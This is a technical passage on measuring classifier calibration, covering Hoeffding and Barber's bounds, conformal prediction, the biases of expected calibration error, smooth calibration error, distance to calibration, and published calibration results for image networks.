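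For one fixed classifier, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability below 0.00067 that the share of errors in 10,000 random cases differs from the error rate over the whole sample space by 0.02 or more. With 1,000 candidates, the probability that at least one of them is off by that much is below 1,000 times this figure, or 0.67, which is a weak guarantee. Widening the margin to 0.03 lowers the bound to 0.00003, so a choice among 1,000 candidates requires only a slightly wider margin.

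Training a neural network selects one function from a vast number of candidates. Seldin notes that their number is not all that matters, because similar functions tend to do well by chance on the same training sets. But the functions a large network can represent are varied as well as numerous. The finished classifier can instead be tested on random cases that played no part in training. Since it does not depend on those cases, the bound for a single fixed function applies.

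### Höltgen's version for finite populations

A sceptic might complain that Hoeffding's inequality explains probability by means of probability, since it bounds the chance of drawing a misleading sample. Höltgen has a version that gets by with counting. Take a finite population of cases, each with a score and an outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not). The average calibration error is the average of score minus outcome. Now list every possible sample of d cases. The share of those samples whose average error exceeds the population's by ε or more is at most

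e^(−dε²/2)

The exponent is a quarter of the one in Hoeffding's bound for values between 0 and 1, because score minus outcome ranges from −1 to 1 and the exponent is divided by the square of the range's width. The claim is that most of the samples on a finite list resemble the population they came from, which does not require repeating the sampling forever.

Höltgen's example is a method with an average error of 0.2, such as a classifier whose scores average 0.9 for events that occur 70% of the time. For the method to look nearly right on a sample, with an error under 0.05, the sample error must differ from the true error by at least 0.15. For a sample of size d = 200, the exponent in the bound is −200 × 0.15²/2 = −2.25, so at most 10.5% of samples are that misleading (Höltgen writes "less than 10%", which is slightly lower than his bound gives). For d = 500, the bound is 0.4%. Both bounds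 are loose. If every score is 0.9 and the population is large, fewer than one in a million samples of size 200 would be that misleading.

Höltgen's argument shows that good calibration in the past is evidence of good calibration in the future if both sets of cases can be treated as unbiased draws from one population. He does not offer it as a solution to the problem of induction. His average lets opposite errors cancel, so a classifier whose scores are too high on half of its cases and too low on the other half can have an average error of zero. The same reasoning can be applied separately to each group of cases with similar scores, provided each group has enough cases.

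For averages, then, the sceptic is wrong. A finite random sample has a precise relation to its population, even an infinite one.

### Two worlds with the same samples

On the same-input reading, the score for an image should equal the frequency of the class among cases with exactly that image. *Beyond Backpropagation* describes training as shaping a function so that the training examples sit on its peaks and troughs, and notes that the function can have other peaks where no training example sits. An input on such a peak may belong to a different class, even if the output there is 1.

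A thought experiment with two worlds illustrates this problem. In the coin-toss world, each time an image turns up, a fresh coin toss decides whether that patient has pneumonia, so every possible X-ray has a conditional class probability of 0.5. In the fixed-label world, one coin toss per possible X-ray decided its label in advance. All patients with the same image therefore have the same label, and the conditional class probability is 0 or 1 for every image.

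If we draw 10,000 cases in which no image occurs twice, the labels are 10,000 independent tosses of a fair coin in both the coin-toss world and the fixed-label world. The only difference is when the tosses took place. Any particular sequence of labels has probability 2^(−10,000) in both worlds, so no statistical test or training method can tell from the data which world it is in. Yet the right score for the next patient is 0.5 in the coin-toss world and either 0 or 1 in the fixed-label world.

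Hoeffding's inequality holds in both worlds, which differ only in the probability of pneumonia for the individual image. In each, the sampled share of pneumonia will be close to one half, and a classifier that scores every image 0.5 is calibrated.

The fixed-label world, where two X-rays that differ by one barely visible pixel have unrelated diagnoses, is implausible, but ruling it out requires a reason from outside the sample.

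### Barber's theorem

Rina Foygel Barber turned this idea into a theorem in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020). The theorem allows a procedure to give an interval for the conditional class probability, such as 0.4 to 0.6, instead of an exact value. For every population, the interval must contain the true conditional class probability of a new random input at least 90% of the time (or at any other chosen level). This requirement is mild because the 90% is an average over training samples and new inputs, so the interval can fail for some kinds of input.

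The theorem covers populations in which no single input has a positive probability, as when brightness can take any value on a continuous scale. In these populations, an interval that meets the requirement must also contain the new case's *label*, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. The proof makes the argument from the fixed-label world rigorous.

1. Start with any population P of this kind and a procedure that is valid for every population. Draw an enormous list of M inputs from P, and give each a label by a single random draw with the class probability that P assigns to it. Then fix those labels for good.
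2. Treat the list as a population in its own right, from which one draws entries at random. In this new population each input's class probability equals its fixed label. The procedure is valid for every population, including this one, so its interval contains the new case's label at least 90% of the time.
3. Draw n training cases and one new case from the list. The chance that any entry comes up twice is at most n²/M. For 10,000 cases and a trillion entries, that is 0.0001.
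4. Without a repeat, drawing from the list is the same as drawing from P itself. So on P the interval contains the new label at least 90% of the time, less n²/M.
5. M belongs to the proof and not to the procedure, so it can be as large as one likes, and the n²/M disappears.

If a fair coin toss decides whether each label is 0 or 1, a narrow interval around 0.5 would be the correct answer for the probability of a 1, but it would never contain the new case's label.

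Barber finds the minimum interval length with a more general form of the same argument, in which the list fixes a probability for each input instead of a label. Suppose each input's class probability is drawn once, uniformly between 0 and 1. Half of all labels are still 1, and a sample without repeated inputs again looks exactly like one from the coin-toss world. A valid 90% interval must therefore contain a uniformly drawn number at least 90% of the time. The chance that an interval contains such a number equals its length, so in the coin-toss world a valid 90% interval has an average length of at least 0.9.

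The sample size n no longer appears, so a billion X-rays would not shorten the interval. A procedure that ignores the data does just as well. It gives the interval from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten and an empty interval the tenth time, so it is valid for every population and has an average length of exactly 0.9.

Intervals can be shorter for other populations. If every input has the same class frequency t, at most 0.5, and the interval is allowed to fail in a fraction a of cases, the smallest possible average length is 1 − a/(2t) when a is below t, and t/(2a) when a is between t and 0.5. For 90% intervals (a = 0.1), this gives the following lengths.

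| Class frequency at every input | Smallest average length of a valid 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 |

Intervals can be short where the input nearly determines the label. But for a disease with a frequency of 1% at every input, the smallest length is 5 percentage points, five times the frequency.

The theorem allows classifiers to estimate conditional class probabilities well. In the coin-toss world, a network might score every image close to 0.5 and be right about all of them. But nobody can guarantee such accuracy in every population, because the fixed-label world is one of them. Barber also shows that the limits are tight. She constructs a valid procedure whose intervals approach the minimum length as the data grow, in any population where some learning method comes to estimate the class probabilities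 accurately.

### What repeated inputs reveal

A training set can't distinguish the fixed-label world from the coin-toss world unless some input appears more than once. Two patients with the same X-ray always have the same label in the fixed-label world, but in the coin-toss world their labels differ half the time. One disagreement rules out the fixed-label world. In the coin-toss world, the chance that ten such pairs all agree is 1 in 1,024.

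Repeats appear sooner than one might expect. A sample of n cases contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so if there are M equally common inputs, the expected number of matching pairs is about n²/(2M). For a trillion inputs, a sample of a million yields half a matching pair on average, and a sample of ten million yields fifty. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, prove that this is where the boundary lies. Their M is the effective support size, the number of distinct inputs needed to account for most of the population. If M is much larger than n², valid intervals cannot shrink, just as with continuous inputs. If M is much smaller than n², they can, and the best possible length is of the order

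M^(1/4) / n^(1/2)

A medical form with twenty yes-or-no questions can be filled in M = 2^20 ways, a little over a million. If all of these are equally common, the boundary is at about a thousand patients. The formula gives 0.32 with 10,000 patients and 0.10 with 100,000, though these are only orders of magnitude because the theorem has constants in front. In practice most combinations of answers are rare, which lowers the effective M. Softmax was introduced with pictures of two by two pixels. At 256 grey levels per pixel, M is 2^32 for these pictures and the boundary is at 65,536 cases. The CIFAR-10 format allows 10^7398 different pictures, so no sample would be large enough without some reason to think that real pictures are confined to a tiny part of that space.

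The surprising part is that M may be far larger than n. With 100,000 patients and a million equally common forms, at least nine in ten new patients hand in a form that nobody in the sample had, and yet a valid interval can be fairly short. The method behind this goes as follows. Half of the data goes into training a classifier in any way one likes. In the other half, one finds every input that occurs at least twice and computes, from its labels alone,

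(average label − score)² − (variance of the labels)/(number of labels)

The subtraction removes the part of the gap that is due to chance. It requires an estimate of the variance, which takes at least two labels for the same input. Suppose the score is 0.5. If an input's two labels are 1 and 0, their average is 0.5 and their variance (dividing by one less than the number of labels) is 0.5. The squared gap is 0 and half the variance is 0.25, so the result is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. If both labels are 1 or both are 0, the result is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25. In the coin-toss world, each result comes up half the time, so the average is 0, which is correct because the true probability is 0.5. In the fixed-label world, the result is always 0.25, which is correct because the score is off by 0.5 for every input and the square of 0.5 is 0.25.

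Because chance decides which inputs repeat, the error on the repeated ones is informative about the error on the rest. The method puts an interval of the same width around every score, including those of inputs that never occurred. Lee and Barber also show that knowing exactly how common each input is would not reduce the lower limit on this width, because all the uncertainty is about the labels.

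### What smoothness buys, and how dimension erodes it

Photographs do not repeat exactly, so estimating their class frequencies requires an assumption that lets us learn about one input from others. The usual assumption is smoothness, meaning that nearby inputs have similar class frequencies. In a common version, the frequency changes by at most a constant times the distance between inputs. This rules out a world in which each input has a fixed label.

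Under this assumption, one can estimate the class probability at an input by averaging the labels of the k nearest training cases. This average has a chance error of about 1/√k, which shrinks as k grows. It also has an error because the k nearest cases are not at the same input. If n cases fill a space of d dimensions evenly, the nearest k lie within a distance of about (k/n)^(1/d), and their class frequencies can differ from the one sought by a similar amount, which grows with k. The two errors are equal at k = n^(2/(2+d)), where the total error is of the order n^(−1/(2+d)), the rate that Barber quotes for this method. With constants left out, this rate gives the following for a million cases.

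| Numbers per input (d) | Neighbours to average (k) | Order of error | Cases needed for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 10^6 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 10^8 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.10 | 10^12 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.32 | 10^24 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 0.87 | 10^204 |

With a million cases and one number per input, such as a patient's age, averaging the labels of nearby cases estimates the probability with an error of about one percentage point. With a hundred numbers per input, the method averages only about one neighbour, so it returns that neighbour's label. The error is then 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the estimate uninformative. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 numbers, the error is 0.996. The errors are this large because even the nearest case is far away in a high-dimensional space.

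Stronger assumptions allow smaller errors. If the slope of the class frequency also changes gradually, the rate improves to n^(−2/(4+d)), but this is still 0.77 for a hundred dimensions and a million cases. It helps more if real photographs occupy only a thin surface within the space of possible ones. If that surface has ten dimensions, the error can be of the order of 0.32, even though each picture consists of thousands of numbers. If the class frequency really follows a logistic curve in the inputs, the error is about √(d/n), or 0.01 for a hundred dimensions. This last gain depends on the logistic assumption being true, because logistic regression can be miscalibrated even with unlimited data when the true frequencies have some other shape.

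The training data cannot establish which assumption about the smoothness of the class frequencies is right. If their smoothness is known, one can construct valid intervals that shrink at the matching rate. Otherwise, the results that Barber reviews rule out an interval for a given input that remains valid for rough frequencies and still shrinks at the faster rate whenever the frequencies are smooth. The narrowness of such an interval therefore always depends partly on an assumption about smoothness.

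Smooth class frequencies in the population also do not guarantee that a network's scores vary smoothly. *Beyond Backpropagation* notes that noise too faint for people to notice can sharply reduce a network's accuracy. The picture still shows the same animal, so the class frequency has hardly changed even though the score has. Smoothness in the population makes accurate estimates possible in principle, but a particular network may not produce them.

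### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, provides a guarantee for new cases without assuming smoothness, but the guarantee concerns labels rather than probabilities. The method gives each input a set of classes that contains the correct class at least 90% of the time, or at any other chosen level, in any population.

A simple version uses a trained classifier and 999 labelled cases that it was not trained on. The classifier gives a score to the correct class of each case, and the 100th lowest of these 999 scores becomes the threshold. For a new input, the set contains every class whose score is at least the threshold. If the threshold is 0.1, the photograph with scores of 0.867 for cat, 0.117 for chicken and 0.016 for dog gets the set {cat, chicken}.

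The guarantee holds because the new case comes from the same population as the 999, so the score of its correct class is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. The score falls below the threshold only if it is among the 100 lowest, which happens 10% of the time. This is true however good or bad the classifier is, but a bad classifier produces large sets.

The 90% is an average over the population. Suppose 80% of X-rays are clear and 20% are blurred. Sets that contain the correct label for all of the clear ones and half of the blurred ones reach 90% overall, but a patient with a blurred image has only a 50% chance of a correct set. Barber cites proofs that, when the outcome can be any number, no method can guarantee 90% for each individual input in every population with intervals of finite length.

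The prediction set also does not give a probability for the input. In the coin-toss world, a set with a single label is right half the time, so to reach 90%, a method has to give at least 80% of patients the set {pneumonia, no pneumonia}, which is always correct but uninformative. Barber points out that when labels are this noisy, the same thing happens even to someone who knows the population perfectly. She concludes that in this case one should estimate the label's probability directly instead of trying to cover the label.

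## Comparing scores with observed frequencies

Anyone with a few thousand labelled cases can count how often an event occurs among cases that a classifier gives similar scores, although a finite sample is not enough to determine the class frequency for one particular photograph. The cases must be held out from training.

### What calibration requires

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if the same-score reading holds at every score v that it gives:

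P(Y = 1 | s(X) = v) = v

Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, gives the example of a badly calibrated forecaster who announces a 90% chance of rain on 100 days, only 50 of which are rainy. With more than two classes, people usually take the top class's score and set Y = 1 when that class is correct.

Calibration matters to anyone who has to act on a score. Gopalan and Hu illustrate this with the decision whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose the loss is 0.1 for carrying one on a dry day and 0.9 for going without one on a wet day. If the chance of rain is p, the average loss is 0.1 × (1 − p) for carrying the umbrella and 0.9 × p for going without, so one should carry it when p is at least 0.1. Applying the same threshold to a calibrated forecast gives the lowest average loss of any rule based only on the forecast. Gopalan and Hu prove that treating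 forecasts as true probabilities is optimal in this sense for every decision of this kind if and only if the forecasts are calibrated.

### Reliability diagrams and ECE

*On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) traces the standard picture of calibration, the reliability diagram, to a 1977 paper by Murphy and Winkler. The diagram groups held-out cases by score into bins, which are intervals between 0 and 1 that can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of cases. Each bin has a bar whose height is the share of its cases in which the event occurred. If the classifier is calibrated, each bar is about as high as the average score in its bin, while a lower bar means overconfidence.

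Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between score and frequency:

ECE = average of |P(Y = 1 | s(X)) − s(X)|

Suppose a classifier gives only three different top scores to 1,000 held-out cases.

| Score | Cases | Correct | Observed frequency | Gap | Share of cases × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 430 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 225 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
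| 0.60 | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| All | 1,000 | 775 | 0.775 | | 0.060 |

The ECE is 0.06. The average score (0.835) also exceeds the overall accuracy (0.775) by 0.06, because no group is underconfident. If 140 of the cases scored 0.60 had been correct, the overall difference would shrink to 0.04, but the ECE would rise to 0.08. The ECE averages absolute gaps, so underconfidence in one group does not cancel overconfidence in another.

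### Chance makes ECE too high

The 0.06 is an estimate from a sample. In a perfectly calibrated group of 100 cases scored 0.8, the observed frequency varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, and about one such group in four has fewer than 76 or more than 84 correct. The average gap between the score and the observed frequency is about 0.03. Because ECE uses absolute gaps, these chance errors don't cancel, so a perfectly calibrated classifier almost always has a measured ECE above zero.

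With the three groups in the table, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of about 0.015 on average, so chance alone does not explain an ECE of 0.06. The gap at 0.95 is nine standard deviations. The gap at 0.80 is a little over two, which is only suggestive. The exact match at 0.60 is partly luck, since the standard deviation there is 0.035.

Smaller groups make the problem worse. If each case scored 0.8 were its own group, the gap would be 0.2 for the 80% of cases that are correct and 0.8 for the rest, or 0.32 on average, even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. People use bins because a neural network rarely gives exactly the same score twice. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves, for a version of binned ECE with squared gaps, that the bias fades as the sample grows, provided the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases.

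Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, used simulations to measure the bias in ECE. They fitted curves to the scores and accuracies of ten image classifiers and drew artificial cases from those curves, so they knew the true error. In one simulation, the classifier was perfectly calibrated and its scores were distributed like those of a real network on CIFAR-10. They drew a million samples of 200 cases each, and the usual ECE, with 15 bins of equal width, was systematically far above the true value of zero. The inflation was worst for perfectly calibrated classifiers, which can therefore appear miscalibrated.

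Small test sets can miss miscalibration. In a simulation with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, Roelofs and colleagues needed more than 10,000 cases to reliably detect a miscalibration of 2 percentage points. With fewer than 500 cases, they could reliably detect only errors above 10 points.

Bins with equal numbers of cases gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 give most pictures a score close to 1, so nearly all cases fall into the top equal-width bin, and the few in the other bins give very noisy frequencies. Bunched scores also make the result sensitive to where the bin boundaries fall. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that, for the confidence the language model GPT-5.2 states in its own answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, ECE differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins.

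### Wide bins make ECE too low

Using fewer bins reduces chance error but lets opposite errors within a bin cancel. Suppose the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 holds 500 cases scored 0.81, of which 89% are correct, and 500 scored 0.89, of which 81% are correct. The average score and the observed frequency are both 0.85, so the bin has no gap, although every score in it is off by 0.08.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured calibration error. For any choice of bins and any classifier whose scores run continuously from 0 to 1, they construct a population in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49.

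They also looked for the effect in a real network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They adjusted its scores with 20,000 held-out photographs, set the bin boundaries with 5,000 more, and measured the error on another 25,000. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and rose with more bins, and they conclude that the true error is at least twice the 15-bin figure. Chance probably contributes to a rise like this unless one subtracts its effect. Their measure is the square root of the average squared gap between score and observed frequency, and with 25,000 cases and 100 bins, even a perfectly calibrated classifier can have a measured error of up to about 0.03.

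Meteorologists had already worked out such a subtraction. For each group, it removes f(1 − f)/(n − 1) from the squared gap, where f is the observed frequency and n the number of cases. Lee and Barber apply the same correction to groups of identical inputs rather than groups with equal scores. In the table of 1,000 cases, the correction lowers the root of the average squared gap from 0.069 to 0.065. Kumar and colleagues prove that with B different scores, the corrected estimate needs a number of cases that grows with √B instead of B, leaving aside logarithmic factors. For 100 different scores, it needs roughly a tenth as many cases.

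Chance pushes binned ECE up and cancellation pushes it down, so the estimate can err in either direction. Roelofs and colleagues found that the least biased number of bins grows with the sample size but also depends on the true calibration curve, which is unknown. Their own method starts with two bins of equal size and keeps adding bins while the bars of the reliability diagram rise from left to right. It assumes that accuracy never falls as the score rises, which seems reasonable for a trained classifier but isn't guaranteed. They also compared the two estimates as ways to choose among three adjustments to the scores of ten networks. Using ordinary ECE, they chose the best adjustment for three networks, and using their method, they did so for seven.

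### Calibration as indistinguishability

Gopalan and Hu propose a way of thinking about calibration that also makes sense of these measures. They compare two lists of cases with the same scores. One list has the real outcomes, and the other has outcomes drawn at random with the score as the probability of "correct", so a case scored 0.8 comes out correct 80% of the time. An observer sees one score and its outcome, without the input, and has to guess which list they come from. The classifier is perfectly calibrated exactly when the two lists have the same distribution of scores and outcomes, so that no observer can beat a random guess.

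In this game, ECE is the largest possible difference between how often an observer answers "real" for real cases and for simulated ones. In the table of 1,000 cases, the best strategy is to answer "real" whenever the classifier is wrong at a score of 0.95 or 0.80. The classifier makes these errors in 70 + 75 = 145 of the 1,000 real cases, or 14.5%. In the simulated list, it makes them in 5% of the half scored 0.95 and 20% of the 30% scored 0.80, or 8.5% of all cases. The difference is 0.06, which equals the ECE.

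The restriction to score and outcome is essential. In the fixed-label world, where every image has a fixed label that looks random, a classifier that scores everything 0.5 passes the test, although someone who knew the images and their labels could immediately tell that its scores were not the true probabilities.

### Why exact ECE jumps

ECE is unstable because the observer can use any strategy, however finely it depends on the score. Suppose there are only two inputs, A and B, which are equally common. A always has the label 0 and B always has the label 1. A classifier that scores both 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0.

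If the score of A drops from 0.5 to 0.499 and the score of B rises from 0.5 to 0.501, each score belongs to only one input. The observed frequency is 0 at 0.499 and 1 at 0.501, so both gaps are 0.499, and so is the ECE. Moving each score by 0.001 toward the correct label has raised the ECE from 0 to 0.499.

Binning does not fix this. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* that an even number of equal-width bins has a boundary at 0.5, which separates the two inputs and gives an error of almost 0.5, while an odd number puts them in the same bin and gives 0. A real network resembles the two-input example because it gives nearly every input a slightly different score, and Błasiok and colleagues expect exact ECE to greatly overstate its miscalibration.

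In general, no finite sample is enough to estimate exact ECE, because estimating the frequency at a score requires several cases with exactly that score. Estimating the class frequency for an image likewise requires several cases with exactly that image.

### Smooth calibration error and distance to calibration

Gopalan and Hu list four properties that one would want from a measure of calibration error.

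- A small error should preserve, at least approximately, what perfect calibration offers, including simple decisions like the one about the umbrella.
- One should be able to estimate it efficiently from scores and outcomes alone.
- A tiny change in the scores should not change it much.
- It should work for more than two classes.

By their account, ECE has only the first property. Smooth calibration error has the first three, and no known measure has all four.

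Smooth calibration error is the largest average of w × (label − score) over weights w between −1 and 1 that change by no more than the score does. ECE is the same quantity without the limit on how fast w changes. For scores of 0.499 and 0.501, the average is 0.2495 times the difference between the two weights. Under ECE, the weights can be −1 and 1, so the error is 0.499. Under the smooth version, they can differ by at most 0.002, so the error is about 0.0005. In the game with the two lists, the limit on w corresponds to an observer whose judgement may change only gradually with the score. Qiao notes that estimating smooth calibration error to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² cases, or about 10,000 for a precision of 0.01, however many different inputs there are.

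Błasiok and colleagues proposed the distance to calibration as a standard for judging the many rival measures. It is the smallest average change in the scores that would make the classifier perfectly calibrated. ECE is the average change needed to replace each score with the frequency observed at that score. In the example, that means moving 0.499 to 0 and 0.501 to 1. The smallest change that calibrates the classifier moves both scores to 0.5, so the distance to calibration is 0.001.

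This is the most intuitive of the three definitions, and it is stable, but it can't be determined from scores and outcomes alone. Gopalan and Hu show this with an example. With one choice of numbers, half of all cases get a score of 0.375, half get 0.625, and the event occurs 50% of the time in both halves.

If there are only two inputs, one for each score, the nearest calibrated classifier scores both 0.5, and the distance is 0.125. But the same data could also come from four kinds of input:

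| Share of cases | Class frequency | Score given | Score in a nearby calibrated classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Here, changing the scores of a fifth of the cases by 0.125 is enough, so the distance is at most 0.025. No statistic of the scores and outcomes can distinguish the two situations.

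The problem is still hard when the inputs are available. Every perfectly calibrated classifier sorts the inputs into groups and scores each group with its own frequency, so finding the nearest one means searching through all possible groupings. Qiao proves that computing the distance exactly is NP-hard even when the whole population is known, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Estimating the distance from samples takes a number of cases that grows at least with the square root of the number of possible inputs, which makes it infeasible for photographs.

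Smooth calibration error is the practical substitute for the distance to calibration. It lies within a factor of two of the smallest distance consistent with the scores and outcomes, and the largest consistent distance is at most four times the square root of the smallest. A smooth error of 0.01 therefore guarantees only that the smallest distance is at most 0.02 and the largest at most 0.57. Błasiok and colleagues prove that no measure using only scores and outcomes can avoid a quadratic gap of this kind. For binned ECE, they recommend shifting all the bin boundaries together by a random amount and adding the average bin width to the result, which gives an upper bound on the distance.

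A small smooth error is also less useful for decisions than perfect calibration. If we swap the two scores in the example, so that A, always labelled 0, gets 0.501 and B, always labelled 1, gets 0.499, the smooth error is still tiny. But anyone who acts when the score is above 0.5 is wrong every time, and doing the opposite would be right every time. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, describe a remedy, which is to add a little random noise to the score before deciding. With noise of up to 0.1 in either direction, the person in the example is wrong about half the time, no worse than someone with a calibrated score of 0.5 for both inputs. A small ECE limits the loss without added noise. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, trusting the scores instead of correcting them lowers the average payoff by at most twice the ECE, or 0.12 for the classifier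 with an ECE of 0.06.

Smooth calibration error shares another defect with ECE. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that on a finite sample, all previously known measures can assign a larger error to the true probabilities than to a constant score. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A classifier that outputs exactly those probabilities never repeats a score, so its exact ECE on the sample is at least 1/3, while the ECE of a constant score of 0.5 shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Their alternative splits the scores into two bins at a random boundary, sums score minus outcome in each bin, adds the squares of the two sums, divides by the square of the number of cases, and averages over all boundaries. Its expected value is the sum of an error term, which is zero when the scores are the true probabilities, and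 a term that does not depend on the scores, so no other scores can have a lower expected value.

### Top class, each class, or the whole vector

With more than two classes, "calibrated" can mean three things of increasing strictness.

- **Top-class calibration:** among cases whose highest score is v, the top class is correct in a share v.
- **Per-class calibration:** for every class, among cases in which that class has the score v, it is the correct one in a share v.
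- **Full-vector calibration:** among cases with exactly the same list of scores, every class occurs as often as its score indicates.

Most published ECE figures for image classifiers cover only the top class. Kumar and colleagues give a medical example of why this may not be enough. If a system gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions, the 10% may matter more than the 50%.

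Even per-class calibration can miss errors. Suppose a classifier for cats, chickens and dogs gives six score vectors equally often, and that the classes occur with these frequencies:

| Scores (cat, chicken, dog) | Frequencies (cat, chicken, dog) |
|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.0, 0.6 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |
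| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 |

A cat score of 0.6 occurs in two rows, with cat frequencies of 0.7 and 0.5, which average 0.6. The same holds for every class and every score, and for the top class. The classifier therefore passes the top-class and per-class checks, even though none of its six score vectors matches the class frequencies in its row. For example, none of the pictures with the scores 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 shows a chicken.

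Checking the calibration of the whole score vector requires many cases with nearly the same scores, and the number of possible vectors grows very quickly with the number of classes. Rounding every score to a multiple of 0.1 gives 11 possible vectors for two classes, 66 for three, 92,378 for ten and about 3 × 10^23 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, whose validation set has 50,000 photographs. Smoothing over neighbouring vectors does not solve the problem. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *h-calibration* that the bias of such estimates grows with the number of classes, and that the sample must grow exponentially to offset it.

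The weaker checks can therefore look good while the vector as a whole gets worse. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a method that adjusts each class's scores separately without rescaling them to sum to 1. Averaged over seven networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the method cut per-class calibration error to less than a tenth of its original value, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. When Resin measured calibration on the normalised vector instead, the error was large.

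## How far trained networks are off, and what recalibration repairs

Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly measured the calibration of trained networks on held-out cases. Image classifiers from the mid-2010s were mostly overconfident, some later designs were close to calibrated, and several of the most accurate recent ones are underconfident. Overconfidence and underconfidence have the same remedy, which is to leave the network unchanged and use labelled cases it did not train on to convert its scores into better calibrated ones.

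### Overconfident networks in 2017

The best-known measurements come from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, in which Guo and colleagues trained leading network designs of the time on six image datasets and four document datasets, and measured the ECE of the top class with 15 equal-width bins. Most values lay between 0.04 and 0.10. The worst was 0.165, for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had an ECE of 0.049 on the same dataset. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average top score was far above its accuracy.

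On ImageNet, a 161-layer DenseNet had an ECE of 0.063 and a 152-layer ResNet had one of 0.055. A network that sorted news articles into 20 topics had an ECE of 0.080, and one that classified film reviews as positive or negative had 0.066. The exceptions were a classifier of house numbers (0.004) and one of Reuters news articles (0.009). They made errors in only 2% and 3% of cases respectively, which left little room for a gap between score and frequency.

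Guo and colleagues then varied one feature of a network at a time. ECE rose when they added layers, widened them, added batch normalisation (which rescales the values inside a network during training) or weakened weight decay (a penalty on large weights). This pattern fits how training on log loss keeps enlarging the logits once a network classifies every training example correctly, though they did not claim that these features cause overconfidence.

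### Newer designs

Four years later, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found no general trend for more accurate networks to be worse calibrated, and released measurements of 180 image models. Two recent designs, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were both more accurate and better calibrated on ImageNet than the networks of 2017, even before recalibration. Most models were still slightly overconfident.

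The reason for the improvement is unclear. Model size does not explain it, since the larger models in most families were slightly worse calibrated. The amount of training data does not explain it either. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one ResNet first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images, and the ECEs after temperature scaling were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. They suspect that the architecture matters, since neither of the two best-calibrated designs uses convolutions, the sliding filters of older image networks.

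They also asked how much such differences matter when a doubtful prediction can be rejected at a fixed cost, as when a clinic sends a scan to a doctor. The larger of two Vision Transformers was wrong on 11.8% of pictures and had an ECE of 0.017, while the smaller was wrong on 19.4% and had an ECE of 0.010. The larger one led to lower total costs at every combination of costs and rejection rates they tried.

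More recent networks tend to be underconfident instead. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) measured ECE on ImageNet using 15 bins with equal numbers of images. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, classified 86.2% of images correctly and had an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 0.038. ConvNeXt was underconfident, as were two other recent designs, BEiT and EVA. If ConvNeXt's scores were too low in every bin, its average top score was about 0.77.

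Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but mention architecture, pretraining and regularisation as candidates. Label smoothing is a plausible contributor, because it trains networks to give the correct class a score below 1. In the 2021 measurements, the only family of models trained with it was also the only strongly underconfident one.

The ranking on ImageNet also does not carry over to other images. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the designs to four sets of medical images, ranging in size from 780 breast ultrasounds to 109,309 retinal scans. On all four sets, ConvNeXt and the older ResNet had lower ECEs than the two transformers, although ConvNeXt had done much worse than the Vision Transformer on ImageNet.

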